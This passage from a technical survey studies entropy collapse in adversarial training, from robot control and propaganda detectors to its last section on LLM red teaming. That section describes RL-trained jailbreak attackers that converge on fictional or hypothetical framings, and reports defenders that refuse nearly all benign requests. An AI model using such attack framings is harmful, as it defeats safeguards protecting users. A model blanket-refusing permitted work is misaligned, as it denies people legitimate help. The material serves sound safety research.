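Ahmed's attacker cannot make a move in the world, so matching pennies is only a rough model of his task. A closer one is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with their regularizer. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, transition probabilities p, rewards R and a discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) of situations that the attacker may show the defender in place of the real situation s. The value of a policy under the worst attacker satisfies

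$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The defender chooses its action based on the false situation ŝ, but the reward and the next situation depend on the real one. For a fixed policy, repeatedly applying this equation converges to the exact worst-case value.

The fair-coin counterexample from Zhang and colleagues shows when randomness helps. One action keeps the agent in its current situation, and the other moves it to the next. Moving gives a reward of 1 in situation 1, and staying gives a reward of 1 in situations 2 and 3. The attacker may show the agent any situation, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The last row of the table applies the same equation to a policy that Zhang and colleagues did not consider.

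| Policy | Value from situation 1 | From 2 | From 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Any other deterministic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.69 nats |
| Stay 90% of the time, whatever it sees | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 0.33 nats |

The coin beats every deterministic policy from situation 1 but loses to "always stay" from the other two. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no policy for this problem is optimal from all three situations. To match "always stay" from situations 2 and 3, a policy must stay whenever it sees either of them. But to earn anything from situation 1, it must sometimes move when it sees situation 1, and the attacker can then show it situation 1 when it should stay.

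The policy in the last row does better than the coin from every start, with less than half the entropy. Training against an adaptive attacker can therefore favour policies that are fairly predictable and ignore their observations, though not fully deterministic ones. Such policies work here only because ignoring the observations reduces performance only slightly.

Now suppose the attacker is frozen and always shows situation 2 in place of 1, and situation 1 in place of 2 and 3. The defender can learn to move when it sees 2 and stay when it sees 1. This deterministic policy earns the maximum of 100 from every start. If the attacks stop, a defender following the same policy stays in situation 1 forever and earns nothing.

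Decoding is harder when a fixed attacker makes situations that need different actions look alike, because the defender may need to remember past observations to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this in their work on learned adversaries, using a small grid with a target and traps, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The attack repeatedly drove a policy without memory into a trap. A solver for partially observed problems found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward. A policy without memory may have to randomise in such problems, so a deterministic policy is not always best against a frozen observation attacker.

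Neither reason to randomise applies strongly to Ahmed's attacks. Rounding would undo them, so they cannot make one window look exactly like another. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the weakness is in the network that approximates the policy, not in the policy itself. The attacker and defender in Ahmed's training are therefore adapting mainly to changes in which errors the network makes, and the game gives the defender little reason to become more or less random.

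### Entropy regularization

One cure for the spiral is to reward both players for randomness. If the defender minimises its loss f and the attacker maximises it, the regularized game is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\mu}\; f(\pi,\mu)-\alpha H(\pi)+\alpha H(\mu)$$

where π is the defender's policy, μ the attacker's and α the strength of the bonus. The solution is called a quantal response equilibrium. Each player still favours better actions but gives some probability to all of them.

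In matching pennies, entropy near the equilibrium is approximately ln 2 − x²/2, so the bonus pulls x toward zero with a force of αx. Each pair of simultaneous gradient steps then multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$$

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the distance shrinks twelvefold in 500 steps, whereas without the bonus it grew twelvefold. At α ≈ 0.05, it neither grows nor shrinks. With α = 0.01, the coefficient Ahmed uses for Adv-PPO, it still grows sevenfold. If only the defender receives the bonus, as in his training, α must exceed 0.1 for the distance to shrink. These thresholds don't apply directly to his training, where rewards and step sizes are on a different scale, but they show why a weak bonus may fail to stop a chase that a stronger one would.

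Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved a general version for an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximises expected payoff minus two penalties, one for moving away from the current policy and one for moving away from a fixed "magnet" policy. If the magnet is uniform, the second penalty acts as an entropy bonus. The players converge if

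$$\eta\le\frac{\alpha}{L^2}$$

where L measures how strongly one player's choice affects the other's payoffs. In matching pennies L is 1. At each step, the guaranteed bound on the divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηα. With α = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves about every 70 steps. With α = 0.01 it takes about 6,900.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, weakened that trade-off. In their methods, each player predicts the next round, then updates against the prediction. The step size no longer has to shrink with the bonus, so the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/α rather than 1/α². The number of steps also hardly depends on the number of actions. They extended the result to games with many situations, if both players observe the situation fully.

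Entropy regularization changes the solution as well as how the players reach it. In a single decision with n actions, a player that maximizes payoff plus an entropy bonus with weight α gives up at most α ln n in payoff. For five actions and α = 0.01, this limit is 0.016. Even after convergence, the policy can still have low entropy if one action is clearly best.

### A slow defender and a fast attacker

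The other cure gives the players different speeds. If the attacker learns much faster than the defender, it is always close to its best response. The defender then effectively minimises its worst-case loss,

$$\Phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$$

which in matching pennies is |x|. That is why the attacker that recomputed its best response at every step kept the defender near 50%.

If both players switch to their best responses in every episode, they can cycle forever, according to a 1990 result by Anne Condon cited in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021). Daskalakis and colleagues proved that two policy-gradient learners reach an approximate equilibrium in a zero-sum game with many states if their learning rates are far enough apart. For an error of ϵ, the slow player's rate scales as $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's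 as $\epsilon^{6}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would require the attacker to learn about 30,000 times faster than the defender. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, so the ratio reflects their method of proof and is not a practical recommendation.

The guarantee covers only the slower player, here the defender, and only on average over training. A version of the defender chosen at random from the run should be nearly as robust as possible, but the last version may not be. If the attacker were the slower player, the guarantee would apply to the attacker instead. A frozen attacker is the limiting case, in which the defender learns infinitely faster than the attacker, so the theorem does not guarantee the defender's robustness.

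Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to adversarial training. Their attacker controls another agent in the defender's environment, but its action takes effect only with a fixed probability. They proved that the defender's average robustness approaches the best possible if the attacker either computes a full best response before each defender step or learns much faster than the defender. In the second case, the learning rates scale as $\delta^4$ and $\delta^8$ for an error of $\delta$.

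Liu and colleagues then tested the theory in Kuhn poker, a game small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. Defenders trained against exact best responses lost the least to a worst-case attacker and varied the least between runs. Results were similar with a gradient attacker that learned fast enough, and worse when both sides learned at the same speed. Equal speeds also made the defender's score oscillate more in simulated robot wrestling. The runs were judged by robustness and stability, so the results don't show what happened to the defender's entropy.

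These results conflict with the experiments of Tessler and colleagues, in which training worked better when the agent took more steps than the adversary. The theorems assume that the defender has unlimited time to learn, but a real training run has a limited number of updates, so a slow defender may not finish.

### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

None of these theorems covers Ahmed's training. The results on learning speeds come closest because they concern policy gradients in games with many situations, but they assume conditions that his set-up does not meet.

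| Assumption | Ahmed's training |
|---|---|
| The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses | The attacker maximises cross-entropy, which turns the defender away from its preferred move whether or not that costs reward |
| Each situation has its own separate probabilities | One network shares its weights across all situations |
| Both players see the whole situation | Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window |
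| Every action keeps a minimum probability | A weak entropy bonus, with no minimum |
| Each update uses fresh experience | 16 gradient steps on each batch |

With separate probabilities and a fixed opponent, every local minimum of the defender's loss is also a global one, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This is not guaranteed for a network. Cen and colleagues point out that even a softmax destroys the structure that standard proofs for simple games rely on. Daskalakis and colleagues leave both softmax policies and function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work.

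Daskalakis and colleagues set a minimum probability for every action by making each player choose uniformly at random in a small share of its moves. If that share were 10% in a game with five actions, no action's probability could fall below 2%, and entropy could not fall below 0.39 nats. A defender that met this condition could not reach entropy as low as Ahmed reports. The theorem therefore rules out the collapse by assumption and does not show whether an adapting attacker would cause it.

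Algorithms based on these ideas can still work where the proofs don't apply. Sokota and colleagues used magnetic mirror descent to train neural networks by self-play in two board games with hidden moves, 3-by-3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The estimated amount that a best-responding opponent could win fell steadily during training. Both players adapted throughout, so co-evolution with deep networks does not always produce an easily exploited policy.

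## Experiments with trained adversaries in control, games and detection

Experiments with simulated robots and games test Ahmed's claim more directly than theory does, because they train neural defenders against neural attackers that keep learning. If an adapting attacker were enough to push a defender into a useless deterministic policy, many of these runs should have failed, but most did not. The more common problem was that a defender beat the attacker it had trained with and lost to a new one. However, most of these studies measured only rewards or win rates, so they would have missed a defender that lost its randomness and still did well.

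### Taking turns

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots while a second neural network pushed on chosen parts of their bodies, such as the foot of the one-legged Hopper. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. The two co-evolved by alternating, with the robot learning for a while against a fixed adversary and then the adversary learning against a fixed robot.

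Pinto and colleagues chose a learning adversary because they expected a robot to overfit to a fixed one, but they did not test this by training against a frozen adversary. Their method gave a higher average reward than ordinary training across 50 policies on each of four tasks, even with no adversary acting on the robot. The best HalfCheetah policy reached a reward of 5,444, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and the best policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, reached 5,854, compared with 5,418. On Hopper and Swimmer the best policies were about equal. The method's policies also performed better against a new adversary trained against the finished policy, and under changes in mass and friction.

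Pinto and colleagues warned that very large adversarial forces make learning unstable. The adversary kept training in all their runs, so they attributed the instability to the adversary's strength rather than to its changing behavior. They did not report policy entropy.

### An attacker that learns to distort observations

Zhang and colleagues' work on learned adversaries came closer to Ahmed's setting. Their attacker distorts the robot's observations, and both the attacker and the robot learn with PPO. They take turns making one policy update each, so the attacker changes after every update of the robot's policy. Unlike Ahmed's agents, the robots act on the distorted observations during training.

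The table gives the reward without an attack and under the worst of six types of attack. For one of the six, a learned adversary, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 candidates against each finished agent and kept the most harmful. They also trained 21 agents with each training method and reported the one with median robustness, so a few lucky runs cannot explain the results.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
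|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Gradient attack on the value estimate | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| State-adversarial regularizer | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned adversary, agent with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
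| Learned adversary, memory and regularizer | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Training against the learned adversary reduced the reward without an attack by at most 30% and raised the worst-case reward on every robot. Adding memory and the regularizer gave the highest worst-case reward on all four robots. None of these agents appears to have stopped performing its task.

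The gradient attack in the second row most closely matches the moving source that Ahmed abandoned. It reduced the reward without an attack by between 9% and 39%, and on Hopper and Walker2d it left the agent less robust than ordinary PPO. In the group's earlier experiments, the same kind of attack had completely ruined performance on Hopper. The method's outcome evidently depends heavily on the details of training.

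Progress against a learned adversary was also uneven. Zhang and colleagues tested the last recipe in the table at five points during training. On Hopper, the reward without an attack was 3,440 after a fifth of the run, 1,161 after two fifths and 3,013 after three fifths. On Walker2d, the reward under one strong attack went from 1,744 to 739 and then to 2,550 in three consecutive tests. HalfCheetah had no such setback. If the Hopper run had stopped at its low point, the adversary would have seemed to be destroying the policy. Ahmed reports a collapse within a few iterations but does not say how long he let those runs continue, so the collapse may have been temporary.

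Agents with an adversary were trained for longer than ordinary agents, with 5 million steps instead of 2 million on every robot except Ant. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that alternating methods need twice the usual number of training steps and have worked only with algorithms such as PPO, which need fresh experience from the current policy. It proposes a method that can reuse old experience.

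### Entropy settings on both sides

Zhang and colleagues did not report policy entropy, but they listed the entropy bonus for each side:

| Entropy coefficient | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, ordinary PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent, learned adversary | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Agent, learned adversary, memory and regularizer | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |
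| Adversary in the same recipe | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

They explained that an agent sometimes needs a larger entropy bonus when it faces an adversary, because the task is harder and the agent must still explore enough. This gives Ahmed some support, since it suggests that an adapting attacker can leave a defender with too little exploration. But their remedy was to increase the bonus, not to freeze the attacker. The most robust HalfCheetah agent in the study had no entropy bonus, even though its attacker changed after every update.

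Even if they had published entropies, nobody could compare them directly with Ahmed's 0.2 nats. Robots like these choose continuous forces, usually by drawing each one from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The entropy of that choice is

$$H=\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)$$

for each force. It is zero when σ is about 0.24 and negative when σ is smaller. If forces range from −1 to 1, a policy with an entropy of 0.2 nats per force has a σ of about 0.30 and still explores widely, whereas the same figure in Ahmed's grid means near-certainty. A test for collapse in a robot would have to look at σ itself, or at how far H has fallen since the start.

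The attacker's entropy bonus has a different effect from the defender's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both players an entropy bonus and describes two extremes. Two fully rational players would reach the most robust solution, but it is hard to find in training. An adversary that acts at random leaves the agent with an ordinary learning problem and a less robust policy. Raising the attacker's entropy therefore also weakens the attack. If a run stays stable after such a change, the cause could be either the higher entropy or the weaker attack.

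### Overfitting to a co-trained adversary

A defender trained against an attacker that keeps learning may still fail against other attackers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained robots against an adversary that added its own action to the robot's, with up to a quarter of the robot's strength. PPO updated both the robot and the adversary after every batch, so neither was ever frozen.

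They then tested each robot against adversaries from runs with other random seeds. The robots did well against the adversaries they had trained with and far worse against the others, although all the adversaries had the same budget. The final training reward would have reflected only the good scores. Each robot and its adversary had converged on a poor solution together, the kind of overfitting that Pinto and colleagues had expected from a frozen adversary.

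When each run had three adversaries and picked one at random for every episode, the robots also held up against adversaries they had not trained against. The three adversaries might have been weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots with altered mass and friction. On one set of these tests, training with a single adversary changed the average reward by −7.4% on Hopper, −1.2% on HalfCheetah and +0.2% on Ant, compared with no adversary. With three adversaries, the changes were +72.6%, +4.5% and +1.5%. On a second set with more uneven friction, training with a single adversary raised Hopper's reward from 472 to 913, and training with three raised it to 1,598.

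The weak results for a single adversary conflict with those of Pinto and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's adversary did better because its designers hand-picked where it could push.

Their explanation of the overfitting involves the attacker's entropy, and can be illustrated by a robot that must walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary's policy has low entropy, the wind is predictable and the robot learns to lean into it, so it falls when the wind stops or turns. If the policy has high entropy and draws each gust from a normal distribution, the gusts cancel out and the robot learns to ignore them. Neither adversary teaches the robot to expect a steady wind from an unknown direction. Several adversaries can, even if each is nearly deterministic, because the robot does not know which it will meet. In this example, variety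 between attackers protects the defender, and the entropy of a single attacker does not measure that variety.

Vinitsky and colleagues judged their robots by reward, so the swaps say nothing about whether the robots themselves became more deterministic.

### Hardening a victim against a frozen adversary

Freezing the attacker leads to a similar failure. Gleave and colleagues took the humanoid robot that had lost most of its games to an opponent lying on the ground and trained it further against that opponent, keeping the opponent's weights fixed. The opponent's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the robot lost its ability to play against a normal opponent.

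They also hardened a robot against a random mix of the adversary and a normal opponent. It resisted the adversary about as well as the robot hardened against the adversary alone, and it forgot less about playing the normal opponent. The normal opponent still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before the hardening.

Gleave and colleagues then reversed the roles, freezing each hardened robot and training a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the robot from before the hardening. The original adversary had made the robot fall without touching it, by taking up positions that confused its policy, whereas the new ones lay flat and tripped it. The researchers saw this as partial progress, because the hardening seemed to protect against confusion, though not against tripping.

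The original victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. An adversary needed only 20 million steps to find their weakness. Long co-evolution had therefore left the victims with a large weakness, and further training against one frozen opponent fixed only part of it.

Another experiment by Gleave and colleagues is relevant to degenerate policies that ignore their inputs. They hid the opponent's position from a victim by replacing it with a constant. The masked victim won 99% of games against an adversary that had won 86% against the unmasked victim. But it did worse against a normal opponent, which won 78% of games, up from 47% against the unmasked victim.

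The adversaries trained with an entropy coefficient of zero, and so did the victims during hardening. Gleave and colleagues did not measure entropy, so it is unclear whether the victims that forgot had also become more deterministic.

### Detectors and fresh attackers

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, compared detectors of state-backed propaganda accounts by training new attackers against each detector. The attacker is a simulated account that chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. The detector reads the account's history post by post and decides to wait, flag the account or let it pass. The detector has only these three actions, so its maximum entropy is 1.10 nats, which makes it more like Ahmed's defender than a robot is.

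The accounts learned to post by copying 12 real Twitter campaigns. Before the co-evolution games, one type also learned to attract engagement, and another learned to evade a separate, frozen detector. In each game, one type of account and one detector took turns learning with PPO. Tian and Rizoiu worried that each side would overfit to its latest opponent and forget older ones, so in a fixed share of rounds they brought back an earlier detector or an earlier batch of posts.

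Tian and Rizoiu's full method adds a stage in which the attackers stop learning. They froze the accounts from ten games, ranked them by how often they escaped detection, and trained a new detector on them from easiest to hardest. During training, they showed the detector more of the accounts it missed most often, so the mix of attackers still changed in response to the detector even though each attacker was frozen.

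They tested four detectors by freezing each one and training fresh accounts against it for 100 PPO iterations. The table gives the share of accounts that escaped detection, first for the original attackers and then for the fresh ones.

| How the detector trained | Copied accounts | Engagement-trained accounts | Evasion-trained accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 12 archived campaigns | 0.41 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.81 |
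| Co-evolution with evasion-trained accounts | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.31 |
| Ten frozen account types, random order | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| Ten frozen account types, easiest first | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.22 |

Each detector's worst case is the largest final figure in its row: 0.81, 0.64, 0.37 and 0.23. The co-evolved detector did well against new accounts of the type it had trained with, missing 31% of them, but it missed 64% of those that started from copied behaviour. It had specialised, as the robots in Vinitsky and colleagues' work did.

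The two best detectors trained only against frozen attackers. The results show that a defender trained this way can resist new attackers, at least when the frozen set is varied. They do not show that freezing is better than co-evolution, because these two detectors also trained against ten types of account instead of one. All but one of the frozen accounts were produced by co-evolution, and the other only copied real campaigns. An attacker given more than a hundred iterations might also do better.

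The exact rates call for some caution because the validation and test results differ. On a separate validation set, two of the three fresh attackers passed 50% against the detector trained in random order, after about 72 and 81 iterations. Their final rates on the test data were 37% and 34%, and Tian and Rizoiu do not explain the difference. No fresh attacker passed 50% against the detector trained on the easiest accounts first.

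Tian and Rizoiu included an entropy bonus for both sides but published neither its size nor the resulting entropies. Their error rates still rule out a collapse to one fixed decision, since a detector that always made the same decision would either miss every propaganda account or flag every ordinary one. The co-evolved detector missed 29% of adaptive accounts and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary ones, so its decisions still depended on its input. Its entropy may nonetheless have been low, because a detector can be nearly certain of each decision while deciding differently for different accounts.

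### When the attacker's entropy collapses

The clearest case of entropy collapse in these studies concerns the attacker. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined PAIRED, a method in which an adversary designs training levels such as mazes. Two agents attempt each level. The protagonist is the one that the method is meant to train, and the antagonist serves as a yardstick. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores:

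$$\text{regret}=V(\text{antagonist})-V(\text{protagonist})$$

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. To earn reward, it must find levels that the protagonist could learn to solve but has not yet mastered. All three networks learn at every iteration.

The adversary builds a maze by choosing cells in a 13-by-13 grid, one at a time. With 169 cells, the entropy of each choice can be at most 5.13 nats. The adversary gets no reward until the maze is finished and both agents have tried it, and the standard settings include no entropy bonus for any of the networks. Mediratta and colleagues observed that the adversary's entropy collapsed before training ended, leaving it with a narrow range of designs. In one version of the task, its mazes contained fewer and fewer walls, so the protagonist was poorly prepared for harder mazes.

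They attribute the collapse mainly to the size of the design space, which the adversary struggles to explore. They also say that the constant changes in the two agents make the adversary's task difficult. This resembles Ahmed's explanation with the roles reversed, but they did not test whether the adversary would keep its entropy if the agents were frozen.

To address this, they added an entropy bonus. In mazes with 25 wall placements, they raised its coefficient from 0 to 0.01 for the adversary and to 0.005 for the two agents. The protagonist's average success on 12 unfamiliar mazes rose from 24% to 45%. In mazes with up to 60 walls, they raised the adversary's coefficient to 0.05, and success rose from 21% to 52%. Because they increased the bonus for the adversary and the agents together, it is impossible to tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from a more varied attacker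 and how much from a more exploratory defender.

Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with a program that edits levels at random and keeps those with high regret. This program has no policy, so it has no policy entropy that could collapse. In the mazes with up to 60 walls, it still did worse than the learned adversary with an entropy bonus.

In a car-racing game, it was the defender that failed this time. The adversary generated tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After about 2 million steps the tracks became simpler, but the antagonist kept doing well on them while the protagonist kept failing, so the adversary had no incentive to change its strategy. After 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive a plain round track. The adapting attacker had trapped the defender in a bad policy, much as Ahmed describes.

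A larger entropy bonus prevented this too. With coefficients of 0.1 for the adversary and 0.05 for the drivers, the protagonist's average reward on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits rose from 26 to 498, and all three networks kept learning throughout. When the two drivers also learned to imitate each other, the reward reached 641. Mediratta and colleagues attribute the failure to an unsuitable sequence of tracks, not to a loss of entropy in the protagonist, so the racing results do not establish what caused Ahmed's collapse. They are still a good reason to try a stronger entropy bonus before freezing the attacker.

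## Freezing one side in language-model red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. When the system is a language model, a second model can write the attacks and a third, the judge, decides whether they worked. Researchers in this field have mostly frozen the defender, whereas Ahmed froze the attacker. The collapse these researchers report is a loss of variety in the attacks, and they disagree about whether an adapting defender prevents it.

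### A reward for success alone

Most of these attackers learn by GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one harmful request, and the judge gives each attack a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used groups of 16 attacks and rewarded each attack with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four attacks in a group succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so training strongly reinforces the first trick that works. Four successes get the same advantages whether they use four different ideas or are four paraphrases of one.

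A reward that ignores variety can still reduce it indirectly. Suppose attacks with a certain opening succeed slightly more often than the rest. In a simple softmax policy, a constant difference in advantage multiplies the odds of that opening by the same factor at every natural-gradient step, so nearly all the attacks can end up using it, even if the alternatives work almost as well. This is the covariance effect that lowers policy entropy in reinforcement learning generally. Tava's objective also penalises the attacker for moving away from the original model, but the penalty has a weight of only 0.005.

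### The refuse-everything shortcut

If training rewards the defender only for avoiding harmful answers, it too can take a shortcut by refusing every request, much as an agent in a grid could always take the same action.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, an attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by taking the shortcut of refusing everything, so the two could not be at equilibrium. The theorem assumes that a refusal counts as safe and earns a reward of zero, so it does not guarantee that the defender's answers are useful.

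Self-RedTeam, the training method in that work, includes benign prompts so that the defender does not maximize its reward by refusing everything. Half of the seed prompts are harmful and half are benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, making harmful requests look benign and benign ones look suspicious. The attacker also earns a reward when the defender refuses a benign request. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise fill half of each defender batch with benign requests, and reward answers that are relevant and detailed. *MAGIC* (2026), another method that trains the two sides in turns, also uses an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts.

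Blanket refusal does happen in practice. In the Self-RedTeam paper's tests, a defence called latent adversarial training cut the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was 94.8%. But benign training prompts do not always prevent the problem. Self-RedTeam lets each side reason privately before writing its message. Without that step, the same model answered 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

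### Conflicting reports on co-training

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender with a single set of weights, so both change at every update. The researchers also trained the model only as an attacker, against a frozen defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by text embeddings. The researchers had another model sort the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks against the frozen defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

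An adapting defender was not enough to produce this variety. Without the private reasoning step, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all, less diverse even than those from the attacker trained against a frozen defender.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO makes attacks more uniform, based on attackers trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's result for a frozen defender. They also list the uniformity as a weakness of their co-training method, which seems to contradict Self-RedTeam, but their evidence for this is only indirect. Between 24% and 26% of a set of older jailbreak prompts still worked on their defender, and they suggest that it had trained against too narrow a range of attacks.

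Their tests of two remedies show that token entropy and attack diversity can be only weakly linked. One remedy applied an entropy bonus to the first five tokens of each attack when average entropy fell below 2 nats. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the updates that raise and lower entropy so that they balance. Each attacker trained for 200 steps.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
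|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 nats | 1.60 nats | 1.17 nats |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised entropy by 57% but embedding distance by only 13%, and it made the attacks less successful. It was also hard to tune. Increasing its maximum coefficient from 0.1 to 0.15 caused entropy to explode and the text to become incoherent.

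Even without a remedy, the attacker was far from deterministic. At 1.02 nats per token, a 100-token prompt is as random as a uniform choice among about $10^{44}$ texts. Yet nearly all the sampled prompts presented the request as part of a work of fiction. The entropy bonus added other professional and creative settings, but Bullwinkel and colleagues judged these to be variations on the same strategy. They concluded that restoring diversity would require rewarding new strategies rather than more random wording. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes related training methods that reward attackers for low word overlap or large embedding distance between attacks.

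### Attack diversity over 24 iterations

Tava's two studies measured diversity while the defender was also learning. Their measure is attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the untrained attacker's diversity that remains:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between attacks written for request b after u attacker updates. The attacker did not train on the 26 test requests.

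In the first study, Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO against a smaller defender. After every two attacker updates, Tava updated the defender once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The first attack on a request succeeded against the original defender 58% to 85% of the time, up from 4% or less.

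The decline was uneven. In one run, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update, and in another it reached 1.66 after the second. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains only part of the loss. Late in training, 63% of successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional framing, which none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes had used. Still, one run divided its successes among four kinds of framing and lost as much diversity as the others, so attacks can become more alike within each kind even when no single kind dominates.

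These runs show that diversity can fall during co-training, but not that co-training caused the fall. Tava therefore ran a follow-up with three conditions: a frozen defender, a co-trained defender, and a co-trained defender facing an attacker with half the learning rate. The success rates below are for attacks on the original defender, so they are comparable across runs.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
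|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The large gap at iteration 12 had almost closed by iteration 24. The remaining difference of 0.033 is small enough to be due to the choice of test requests. In this setup, updating the defender delayed the loss of diversity by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

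Slower learning alone does not explain the delay. When 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.87 with the co-trained defender and 0.64 with the frozen one. Once at least 70% succeeded, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. Halving the learning rate looks less effective when compared at similar success rates. The attacker trained that way had an ADR of 0.995 at iteration 12, but five out of six of its attacks still failed at that point. At 50% to 60% success, its average ADR was 0.71.

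Each condition had only one run, so chance could account for part of the delay. The co-trained and frozen conditions were identical until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. The attacker facing the frozen defender also made a far larger first update than the co-trained attacker did. The co-trained run was also unusually diverse. The three co-trained runs from the earlier study had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. The average over all four co-trained runs is 0.76, which makes the gap to the frozen condition about 0.27 rather than 0.40.

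The defender also changed very little. Each update took about 12 optimiser steps, on at most 64 pairs that favoured refusing an attack and 32 that favoured answering a benign request. Over the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of training attacks succeeded against the co-trained defender, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen one. By this measure, the co-trained defender was no harder to attack. The experiment therefore tests a weakly adapting defender, and one that adapted more might have preserved more diversity.

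### Tracing the loss to the reward

Tava proposes that the success-only reward causes the narrowing. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were closer together than the attacks as a whole. In the follow-up, attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest. An attacker that learns from its successes therefore tends to concentrate on a smaller region.

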